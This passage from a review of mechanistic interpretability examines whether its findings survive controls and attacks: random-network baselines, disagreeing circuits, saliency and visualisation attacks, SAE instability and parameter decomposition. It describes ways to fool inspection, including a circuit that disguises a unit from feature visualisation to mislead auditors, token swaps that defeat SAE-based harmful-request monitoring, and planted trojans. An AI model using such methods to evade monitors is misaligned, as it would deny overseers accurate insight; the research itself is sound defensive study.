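Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They then want researchers to report the whole range of explanations that the evidence allows, much as clinical researchers report a range for the size of an effect. Some disagreements would then be harmless, because two teams that find different circuits might each be right that their circuit is sufficient, though wrong to call it the only mechanism.

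### Random networks as a control

To catch dead salmon, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing a trained network with random ones. A researcher makes *B* copies of the network, replaces their parameters with random numbers and applies the same interpretability method to each. If *m* of the random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

(1 + *m*)/(*B* + 1).

Comparing a trained network with random copies of it estimates how often a random network would do as well. With 20 copies, a finding is significant at the 5% level only if the trained network beats all of them, which gives a p-value of 1/21, or about 4.8%. If even one copy does as well, the p-value is 2/21, or about 9.5%.

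Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes for sentiment in BERT, a widely used language model. They trained a probe at each layer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Every probe did much better than guessing, which researchers might once have taken as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. But none did significantly better than probes trained on copies of BERT with random parameters. Random parameters scramble information about the words in a review without destroying it, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the probe itself can learn to tell them apart.

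Some findings passed the test. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though the margin was smaller than their margin over a simple baseline. Probes for where places are located also did better on the later layers of a small trained model than on copies that kept only the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the start.

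But with only 20 random copies, the test can miss real differences. The advantage of trained BERT on sentiment grew in the later layers, and more copies might have made it significant. Correcting for testing 12 layers would also require more copies, because it lowers the threshold to about 0.42%, which takes at least 239 copies to reach. Failing this test therefore means that the evidence is too weak to show that training produced the representation, but the representation may still exist. Tigges and colleagues had better evidence for their sentiment direction in other models, because erasing it damaged the model's classification of reviews far more than erasing random directions did.

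Saliency maps had failed a similar control years earlier. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced all of a network's parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced almost the same map. Training networks on shuffled labels often made little difference either. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. People notice edges, so the maps looked sensible even when they revealed little about the network. In one experiment, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in another they helped only slightly.

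*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on several randomised versions of each model. A language model described what activated each of 100 sampled features, then used the description to judge which words in new examples should activate the feature. Researchers often treat success at this task as a sign of a good SAE.

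In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave a word different random numbers each time it appeared. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones. An earlier study of a one-layer model had also found a clear difference.

The features from the trained and random models differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues measured whether each feature responded to a single word (or word fragment) or to many. In the trained models, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few words in every layer. A feature that responds only to "river" is easy to describe, so it earns a high score even if the network has learned nothing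 about rivers. The experiment therefore discredits the score as evidence of learned features, but it doesn't show that SAEs find only word detectors in trained models.

### When reasonable choices give different circuits

A finding can also depend on choices that researchers rarely discuss. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such choices changed the conclusion of a circuit analysis. He was motivated by the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. He writes that an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion, so a circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst would produce an incompatible one.

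The study used the smallest GPT-2 and a standard task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven aspects of the analysis, including how to remove parts of the network, how to score a circuit and how large a circuit to accept, using only options from published implementations. He preregistered the study, recording his hypotheses and analysis plan before running it. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour came from early, middle or late layers and how widely it was spread.

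Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. If a fraction *p* of these circuits leads to a particular claim, the chance that two circuits chosen at random lead to different claims is approximately

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … ).

This "flip rate" was 73.2%. The most common claim, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour was spread widely across early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it was in a few parts of the late layers. A typical pair of the circuits behind these claims shared only 4% of their connections.

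Agreeing on a single setting would not have helped much. The most influential choice was how to score circuits, and even if every analyst had scored them the same way, the flip rate would have been 59.4%. Circuit size had a larger effect. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers were responsible, the rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits matched for size gave 38.2%, so the method did better than chance, but two analysts would still have disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

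That lower figure partly reflects agreement that means little. All circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim, but so did random circuits of that size, because circuits that large involve nearly every part of the network. But about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer only about half the time. A careful analyst might reject them as unfaithful, which would remove some of the disagreement. The study covers one model and one task, and a second model had yet to be tested. More than half of the planned combinations produced no circuit, and one scoring method accounted for 52% of those that did.

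Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between repeating an experiment with different random seeds, which tests whether its numbers are stable, and changing the set-up, which tests whether its conclusion is stable. In Mahale's study, the seed determined which example sentences were selected and accounted for almost none of the disagreement. Researchers who only reran their analysis with new seeds would have seen stable results and missed the problem.

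Analysts could remove the disagreement by all using the same settings, but their shared answer would then rest on convention and might still be wrong.

### What it means for an attention head to have a role

Researchers often say that an attention head has a role, such as performing addition, after several experiments support the same conclusion. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence for such claims. A head is *necessary* if removing it damages the behaviour. Information is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the head's activations. A *repair* succeeds if putting the original activations back undoes the damage. The most demanding test is *transfer*, in which a researcher moves the activations into a different prompt to see whether the supposed role carries over.

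The study looked at simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. In one of them, a version of Qwen, five heads seemed responsible for adding and subtracting times. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of task was 0.486, a factor of about 1.6. A probe could identify the task from the heads, and restoring the most important head's activations while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage caused by removing that head.

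Quirke then took that head's activations from an addition prompt and put them into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Activations from a different subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something about the general context. Without this control, a researcher could easily have reported that the head carried an instruction to add.

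Eight heads or groups of heads passed the tests for necessity, decodability and repair, but none passed the test for transfer. Quirke does not conclude that these models contain no transferable instructions. He ran the full test on only about eight of 15 combinations of model and task. He also checked whether a similar technique could detect an instruction known to be transferable. The technique raised a model's success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. His transfer tests used prompts of the second kind, so some of the failures may be due to limits of the technique.

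A head could also contribute to addition without carrying an instruction to add that works in other contexts, just as a car needs its fuel pump to run even though the pump doesn't steer it. The evidence supports the claim that these heads matter to the task, but not the more interesting claim that they carry such an instruction.

### A chip with known workings

Neuroscientists had already seen how removal experiments can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, from its transistors to the overall flow of its logic, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' findings against the truth.

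Jonas and Kording treated three old video games as the behaviours of a microprocessor and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others. Transistors carry out basic operations that any program can use, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might have concluded that these were the transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Other methods also found structure in the data, but Jonas and Kording concluded that these methods did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

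Jonas and Kording's chip study is a problem for mechanistic interpretability if Sharkey is right that the field inherited its methods from neuroscience. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording could already record and change anything in the chip, as interpretability researchers can in a neural network. But people designed the chip to run any program, while training shapes a network around its tasks, so specialised parts may be more plausible in a network. The study shows that a successful removal experiment can suggest a false explanation, but not how often this happens in language models.

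### What passing the tests would establish

These failures did not involve attackers, and few can be excused because the field is young. Random-network controls for saliency maps date from 2018, and anyone who can train a probe on a small model can train it again on copies with random weights. The failures also do not justify dismissing the whole field. The probes for parts of speech passed a test that the sentiment probes failed, so ordinary controls can separate better findings from worse ones.

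Researchers need tests like these to justify claiming that they have described a network, but passing them doesn't make the description useful. The tests establish even less about security, because beating 1,000 random networks doesn't test a probe against a network designed to fool it. Compact proofs come closer to assurance because they guarantee a minimum accuracy, but only for the inputs and accuracy measure the researcher specified.

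Strict standards can also discourage exploration. Nobody had predicted the sentiment unit, so a rule that researchers must state a hypothesis first might have prevented its discovery. Nguyen observes that successful results in AI typically come from exploratory research rather than experiments that confirm a prediction. Leavitt and Morcos don't want to abolish exploratory research, since they regard intuition as the source of hypotheses worth testing.

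Even a preregistered comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion. Mahale's made real circuits look less stable than random ones, with flip rates of 73.2% and 67.7% respectively. When he compared circuits of the same size, the real ones were more stable, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for the random ones.

Researchers can search as freely as they like without losing rigour, provided that they test what they find on a separate set of data before reporting it as a discovery. Suppose they search 1,000 features, none of which has a real connection to deception, and about 50 look promising at the 5% level. If they test those 50 on fresh data with a threshold of 0.1%, the chance that even one survives is at most 5%.

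## What attacks on interpretation methods have shown

Testing a finding on new data can show that it arose by chance, but new data consists mostly of typical inputs. An attacker searches for unusual inputs and can keep trying until one works. Since 2017, researchers have run such searches against saliency maps, pictures of what a unit detects, and sparse autoencoders.

Let *f*(*x*) be the network's output for an input *x*, and *E*(*x*) the explanation of that output. An attack on the explanation is a search for another input *x*′ that meets three conditions:

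- *x*′ is close to *x*, so ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε;
- the output hardly changes, so |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ τ;
- the distance between *E*(*x*) and *E*(*x*′) is as large as possible.

The attacker chooses the limits ε and τ and how to measure the distance between explanations. For classifiers, attackers usually replace the second condition with the requirement that the predicted class not change.

### Why curvature makes such attacks possible

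Take a network with two inputs that computes

*f* = *x*₁ + sin(100*x*₂)/100.

The simplest saliency map scores each input by its gradient (how fast the output changes with it). For a model that computes *x*₁ + sin(100*x*₂)/100, the gradient for *x*₁ is always 1, and the gradient for *x*₂ is cos(100*x*₂). At *x*₂ = 0 both are 1, so the two inputs look equally important. If an attacker moves *x*₂ to 0.0157, the output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient for *x*₂ falls to about 0, so *x*₂ seems not to matter. At *x*₂ = 0.0314 the output returns to its original value, but the gradient for *x*₂ is about −1.

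A ripple of height *a* and frequency ω changes the output by at most *a* (0.01 in the example), but its gradient can reach *a*ω (1). Its curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes, can reach *a*ω² (100). A linear network has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere and this attack can't work on it.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) shows that a small change δ to the input changes the gradient by about *H*δ, where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives. It also explains why the problem is worse for inputs with more values. Consider a single unit with weights *w* and a curved activation function. An attacker who pushes each input value slightly in the direction of its weight's sign changes the importance scores by a proportion that grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the *d* weights are equal and the weight vector has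 length 1, that sum is √*d*, which is about 55 for a small image of 3,072 values and about 390 for one of 150,000. All the scores in this one-unit model rise or fall together, so the importance map would look the same. A real network has many units with different weights, so a push can change some regions of the map more than others.

The same push would also change the single unit's output. In a larger network, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the explanation fastest was roughly perpendicular to the one that changed the prediction fastest. An attacker can therefore change the explanation without changing the prediction.

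### Saliency maps and influential examples

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked saliency maps for 512 photographs that a small image classifier had labelled correctly. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible, and a third moved the highlighting to a place the researchers chose. In a photograph of a lorry, the third attack moved the highlighting from the lorry to a cloud above it, and the network still labelled the image correctly. Of the three kinds of map tested, the hardest to attack was integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the photograph.

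Random noise alone could cause some of the instability. When the researchers raised or lowered each pixel's value by 8 at random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But unlike the deliberate attacks, random noise mostly preserved the map's overall shape.

They also attacked influence functions, which estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. Their classifier told roses from sunflowers with 97.5% accuracy. After an attack of the same size on the test image, only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five. In one case, the network's confidence that the image showed a sunflower increased, while the training images ranked as most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

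### Pictures of what a unit detects

A feature visualisation is an image generated to excite one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Researchers use the image to infer what the unit detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone who controls the network can make these images depict almost anything.

They started with Inception-V1, an image classifier. Suppose it has a unit *F* that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that the visualisation process produces. A new unit *A* then computes

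*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. During visualisation, *E* is 0, the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualises it sees a doughnut. A variation on the circuit displayed the Mona Lisa. When the researchers disguised every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

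A second attack, which needed no classifier, added units to another network. Visualisations excite units much more than photographs do, and the added units switched on only at those high levels, staying silent for every photograph. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Geirhos and colleagues admit that an attacker may rarely have this much control, although a company that wants to hide something from an auditor would have it. They used the attack mainly to design a test for networks that nobody has tampered with. Their circuit sends photographs and visualisations along different paths, so they checked whether the original Inception-V1 does too. They scored the similarity between activations on a scale where two photographs of the same class average 1 and two photographs of different classes average 0. Visualisations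 scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two-thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what visualisations can reveal. A visualisation shows the input where a unit's activation is highest, but knowing a function's peak reveals little about its other values. Suppose that, as an image gradually becomes more doughnut-like, one unit's activation rises steadily from 0 to 1, while another's stays at 0 for nine-tenths of the way and then rises quickly to 1. Both units have the same visualisation, but four-fifths of the way along, the first is at 0.8 and the second at 0. For neural networks in general, knowing where a unit's activation is highest and lowest cannot guarantee better predictions of its other activations than always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, and the units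 that training produces may be more predictable, so the test on the unaltered network is more troubling in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Changing one word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked SAE features in three language models with two to nine billion parameters. Each attack replaced or added a single token (a word or part of a word), and they searched for the token that changed the features most.

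In their main experiment, on harmful instructions, attacks meant to cause as much disruption as possible left only 20–30% of the original text's most active features in place. Attacks meant to make the features match those of an unrelated, harmless text nearly doubled the overlap. Attacks on individually chosen features succeeded in switching them on or off more than 60% of the time overall, and about 90% of the time when switching them off. These figures average over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better. The attacks consistently failed to switch on the features that were initially least active, probably because many of those never activate on any text.

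A new word can change what a text means, and then its features should change too. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained probes on the network's activations to recognise one broad property in each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. On the attacked texts, the share of cases the probes missed rose by between 0 and 4.5 percentage points. The network still represented the main property even though the SAE's list of features had largely changed. The probes tested only that property, so the activations may have changed in other ways, but someone monitoring for harmful requests would care most about whether the request was harmful.

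The researchers also had another language model swap single words for synonyms without trying to cause damage. These swaps lowered the overlap by about 30% but never switched any of the chosen features on or off. Everyday rewording disturbs the list as a whole, but controlling a particular feature seems to take a deliberate search. Li and colleagues suggest using such attacks to filter out unreliable features, and say their results are not a verdict against SAEs.

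### Following the fault into the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested five small open models with three degrees of rewording. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. If two lists of 20 share *m* features, this score is *m*/(40 − *m*). The table uses this formula to convert their averages across layers into approximate numbers of shared features.

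| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 of 20 | 6 | 5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 15 | 14 |

The models differ enough that a result for GPT-2's SAE is weak evidence about Gemma 2's. Results also depend on the type of tool. After one word was replaced with a synonym, a transcoder, which imitates what part of a layer computes, kept about 18 of its 20 strongest GPT-2 features, compared with 11 for the SAE.

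Some of this instability comes from the networks. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction after 21% of the single-synonym swaps, so a faithful explanation should sometimes change too. To separate the network's instability from the interpretation method's, Ladner and Althoff calculated a guaranteed upper bound on an SAE's reconstruction error throughout a region around a sentence. An attack shows only that the error can be at least as large as the worst case it finds, whereas the bound also covers untested inputs in that region.

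Ladner and Althoff then retrained a GPT-2 SAE on whole regions instead of single points. Its guaranteed maximum error fell by about 90%, and it used 81% fewer features. But they still could not guarantee that more than two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive rewording. They attribute this mostly to GPT-2, since the SAE now follows it closely. That is reasonable but unproven, because more features may survive than they can guarantee. Their method also covers only one layer at a time, since current verification tools can't follow a region of inputs through a whole language model.

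Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a cause inside the SAE itself. A TopK SAE scores every feature and keeps only the *k* highest. If *k* is 2 and the top three scores are 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00, the SAE drops the third feature. Raising the third score by 0.02 would make the SAE keep that feature and drop the second, even though the network's activations have hardly changed.

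Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts and measured how often features stayed active. For rare features, those active in 0.5% to 5% of sampled activations, the rate fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as *k* rose from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so anyone choosing settings by reconstruction error would have picked the less stable ones. In one GPT-2 layer, the features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. The researchers then trained the SAE to keep its original features ranked above the ones that tended to displace them. Rare features stayed active 8.83 percentage points more often on texts that had not been used to design the repair.

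SAE features can vary even when the text stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that about 8% of the features in its main experiment still depended on the random start of training after ten billion tokens.

### Bugs or features

Whether an attack on an explanation discredits the tool depends partly on why tiny changes affect networks so much. An explanation that highlights the patterns involved is of little use if they are meaningless glitches. But if the network uses those patterns to get the right answers, the explanation may be accurate even though people can't make sense of it.

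Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are real evidence. Let φ(*x*) measure some pattern in an image *x*, and let the correct label *y* be +1 or −1. The pattern is useful if the average of *y*φ(*x*) is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Training favors useful patterns whether or not they are robust, so networks learn patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse.

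To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to training images until a standard classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the images looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
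|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a fixed new class for each old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most surprising. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learned from what people can see would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new classifiers must have learned from patterns that people can't see and that also work on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They want developers to change the training instead.

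Casper reviewed seven lines of evidence on this question and considered the relabelling experiment strong support for the "features" side. He found three others inconclusive. For example, an image that fools one network often fools another, but this could mean that both learned the same useful pattern or that both made the same mistake. He concluded that, at least for images, there are useful patterns that people can't interpret, which is a problem for methods that rely on human intuition. Filan objected that a mathematical pattern can look random until someone finds the theorem behind it, so people might still come to understand these features through steps that make sense to them. Casper agreed this was possible but thought it would probably require a new vocabulary for describing what networks do.

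Some attacks do exploit bugs, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes as blind spots in one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made altered images from which a classifier could not learn anything that worked on ordinary photographs. He did this by requiring that the images fool one network but not others trained in the same way. Casper took the need for this extra requirement as a sign that ordinary attacks mostly exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these hidden patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose.

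### Crowded features as a cause

A third explanation, from interpretability research, is that features in superposition interfere with one another, so an attacker can add up many small effects. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. On ordinary inputs, so many features would seldom push in the same direction at once.

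Casper was sceptical of the early evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. Elhage and colleagues had shown only that superposition and vulnerability rise together, and a network with more features might be easier to attack because it gives the attacker more features to exploit. He also cited a study in which deep, narrow networks resisted attacks better than shallow, wide ones, although he expected narrow layers to have more superposition. A commenter replied that two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, whatever their shape. Casper answered that a thin layer still has to carry more information per neuron. The commenter was also surprised that he counted the evidence as support for the "features" side, because superposition could explain both why attacks are bugs and why they are so common.

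Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, later tested the idea by intervening. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature appeared in the data. When features were rarer, the networks used more superposition and became easier to attack. This change also affected how many features each network stored, so the experiment doesn't fully answer Casper's objection. Training the networks on adversarial examples then reduced superposition, even when the data had the same mix of features. In a larger image classifier, SAEs reconstructed the activations better after adversarial training, which suggests less superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a classifier of that size, so they didn't test whether superposition makes it easier to attack.

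If they are right, the same crowding makes networks both easy to fool and hard to interpret, so making a network more robust would also make it easier to interpret.

### Which attacks count against the tool

In the example with the ripple, the gradient is correct at both points. The output responds to tiny changes in *x*₂ at the first point but not at the second, so the attack reveals something about the network. Ghorbani and colleagues say the same of their own attacks on saliency maps. But the first map does not show that *x*₂ matters as much as *x*₁. Starting from *x*₂ = 0, no change to *x*₂ can move the output by more than 0.01, while raising *x*₁ by 1 moves it by 1. Someone who wants to know about larger changes could average the gradient for *x*₂ over a distance of 0.1 in each direction. The average is about −0.05 at the first point and 0 at the second, so the attack then has little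 effect. But the averaged gradient measures something different, so its stability does not show that the original gradient was wrong.

An attack is evidence against a tool when it changes the explanation but not what the explanation is supposed to describe. The TopK cutoff is the clearest case, because a very small change in the network's activations can make the SAE swap two features. Li and colleagues' attacks are also evidence against using SAE features to monitor for harmful requests, since the probes could still detect most of those requests from the network's activations. The changes that Ladner and Althoff measured are harder to attribute to the tool or the network, because GPT-2 itself often behaved differently after a word was replaced with a synonym.

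Feature visualisations fail in another way. The picture of a doughnut correctly shows what activates the altered unit most. But researchers use such pictures to learn how a unit responds to photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues' circuit shows that a picture need not contain that information. Their test on the unaltered network is stronger evidence against feature visualisation than the circuit is, because nobody designed that network to mislead.

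Whether the fault lies in the interpretation method or in the network matters less to someone who has to act on the explanation. A doctor who uses a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy could choose wrongly in either case. Attackers have also defeated detectors that read a model's activations, and operators who depend on such a detector are unprotected wherever the fault lies.

A tool can be hard to attack and still be useless. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE that lists the same safe features for every input. No rewording could change its list, so it would get a perfect score for stability. The saliency maps that resemble edge detectors might also score well, because they barely depend on the network. Anyone who reports that an explanation survived an attack should also check that it changes when it should, for example by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers.

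## Whether the field has repaired its earlier failures

Critics and attackers have found faults in most of interpretability's main tools, but the field could still be making progress if researchers repair those faults and keep what was right. The longest chain of repairs in mechanistic interpretability starts with the problem that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Lakatos would ask whether each repair predicted anything new or only explained the problem away.

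### From neurons to dictionaries

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey describes the years from about 2012 to 2021 as a time when finding readable structure inside a network was itself a contribution. In 2016, researchers reported neurons with several meanings in artificial networks, and in 2018 Olah stressed how much trouble these neurons caused for the whole programme. Superposition was already available as an explanation, but Sharkey sees little concrete progress on the problem before 2022.

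Superposition explained the failure and also made a prediction. If features are directions that are rarely active, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should be able to find them without labels, and they should have clearer meanings than neurons do. Two teams reported in 2023 that this worked in language models. The prediction could have failed, so this repair was progressive. Heap and colleagues' results with randomised models make the confirmation look weaker now.

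SAEs also brought a small anomaly of their own, called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1, is active at strength *a* and the SAE reports a strength of *z*. Training minimises

(*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*,

which is lowest at *z* = *a* − λ/2. If λ is 0.4, the SAE reports a strength of 1 as 0.8, and a strength of 0.2 as zero. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty on strength. This repair removed a known error and predicted little else, and it introduced the unstable cutoff that Huang and colleagues studied.

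### Features that split and features that go missing

A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Feature absorption is harder to notice. An SAE may have a feature that activates on nearly every word starting with S but not on "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represents its first letter. Someone who read the first feature's description would have no reason to expect the exception.

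The training formula encourages absorption. Suppose "short" activates two perpendicular directions at strength 1, one for starting with S and one for the word itself. With a separate feature for each direction, the strengths add up to 2, so the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the activations equally well at a strength of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the dictionary in which the starts-with-S feature fails to activate on "short".

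In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues measure feature splitting and absorption with a spelling task. They train a probe to detect a word's first letter using only *k* of the SAE's features. The probe's F1 score combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of cases it finds. If allowing one more feature raises this score by more than 0.03, they count the letter's feature as split. For L, the score rose sharply when the probe could use two features instead of one, while for N it hardly changed. To measure absorption, they look for words whose first letter the chosen features miss, and use ablation to find the feature that carries the first-letter information instead.

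Sparser SAEs split features more often, and both wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates of absorption. This is evidence against the hope that bigger dictionaries would solve the problem. Sharkey notes that small dictionaries miss features and that the features in large ones aren't basic units. Researchers had not predicted absorption from superposition, and they explained it afterwards from the way SAEs are trained. Their explanation correctly implies that sparser SAEs should absorb more, but this is a modest success, and the theory it supports is about the faults of SAEs.

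Researchers have since designed SAEs to reduce these faults. *Tree SAE* (2026), which arranges features in a hierarchy, uses Chanin and colleagues' spelling tests to check for splitting and absorption. Critics once had to argue about these faults, but a standard test can now show that a claimed fix has failed. The bar is low, however. The test counts a feature as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4, and a feature that finds a third of the cases and is right half the times it fires scores exactly 0.4. Designers who aim at this test might also remove absorption in spelling but leave it elsewhere. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists splitting and absorption among the failure modes of SAEs, alongside duplicated and "dead" features.

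### Taking apart the parameters

Sharkey's proposed remedy is to decompose the network's parameters instead of its activations. If θ is the full list of parameters, researchers look for components such that

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ,

where each component carries out one mechanism. If one of them stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should not change the network's answer to a sum. Researchers search for components that are as simple as possible, and as few as possible of which are needed for any one input. A feature then becomes whatever property of the input activates a particular mechanism, which gives the word a definition it had lacked.

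The requirement that the components add up to θ is meant to prevent splitting and absorption. Designers can make an SAE's dictionary as large and sparse as they like, but they can divide a fixed set of parameters only so far. Sharkey adds that no mechanism can be missing, because anything unexplained must still be in one of the components. A commenter objected that researchers might explain the small components and be left with a large one they couldn't explain, even though the components still added up to θ. Another commenter asked what happens if unrelated mechanisms need the same parameters at full strength, and feared that the method might then return the whole original network as a single component.

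Adam Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument and asked why the change was so fundamental. Sharkey replied that he had designed the method to solve the existing anomalies, so it was bound to resemble what came before. He had not claimed it was a new paradigm. He said that at the time it promised to resolve the anomalies only in theory, because the available methods were not scalable or robust enough to demonstrate it.

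Sharkey and his co-workers have now built an attack into the method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's parameters into small parts, only a few of which should be needed for any input. During training, an adversary searches for the supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage. Suppose a decomposition contains two spurious parts that exactly cancel each other. A test that removes all the unneeded parts together would miss the mistake, because removing both changes nothing, but an adversary would catch it by removing only one, which would break the network.

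This is the most direct response in the chain to the complaint that interpretability ignores worst cases, and it makes a claim that can be tested and found false. But the method trains for this property, so surviving the removals on familiar text partly reflects fit to the training data. A stronger check would repeat the attack on unfamiliar text and measure splitting and absorption in the result. Parameter decomposition offers a good explanation of the old anomalies and a clearer definition of its target, but neither is yet a successful prediction about how a network behaves.

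### A field without a scoreboard

One critic sees the same history as a series of fads. In this account, saliency maps, the study of single neurons and SAEs each attracted great enthusiasm, then stalled when follow-up work found that their insights were mostly noise, easy to fake or true only in hand-picked cases. The critic thinks this could be negative progress, because researchers spend their time disproving old claims instead of building on them.

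The critic blames habits that interpretability researchers brought from mainstream machine learning. A new image classifier has to beat a public score, so people drop bad ideas quickly even if they test them hastily. Interpretability has no such score for whether researchers understand a network's internals, so researchers who test ideas just as hastily can fool themselves for years.

The critic admitted to being a little harsh and thought sparse autoencoders might still have some promise. The repairs also build on each other more than the critic suggests, since each began from a specific, documented fault in the one before. But documenting a fault does not fix it, and without a common test it is hard to tell whether a new method improves on the old one.

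A commenter suggested that the missing test was to train a network to use a known algorithm, then check whether interpretability methods could find it. The critic welcomed the idea but doubted that a network forced to learn a particular algorithm would resemble an ordinary one.

### Planted trojans and known circuits

Planting a behaviour is easier than planting a whole algorithm. In 2023 Casper and his colleagues tested interpretability tools by hiding 12 trojans in an image classifier. Each trojan made the classifier give a chosen wrong answer when an image contained a secret trigger, such as a small patch or a change of style. Saliency tools often failed to reveal a trigger even in images that contained it. People judged the other tools' output through multiple-choice tests, which was slow and expensive, and an AI model did poorly when it took the tests in their place. Several tools together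 worked better than any one alone. The benchmark let researchers check tools against a known answer, but it covered only images.

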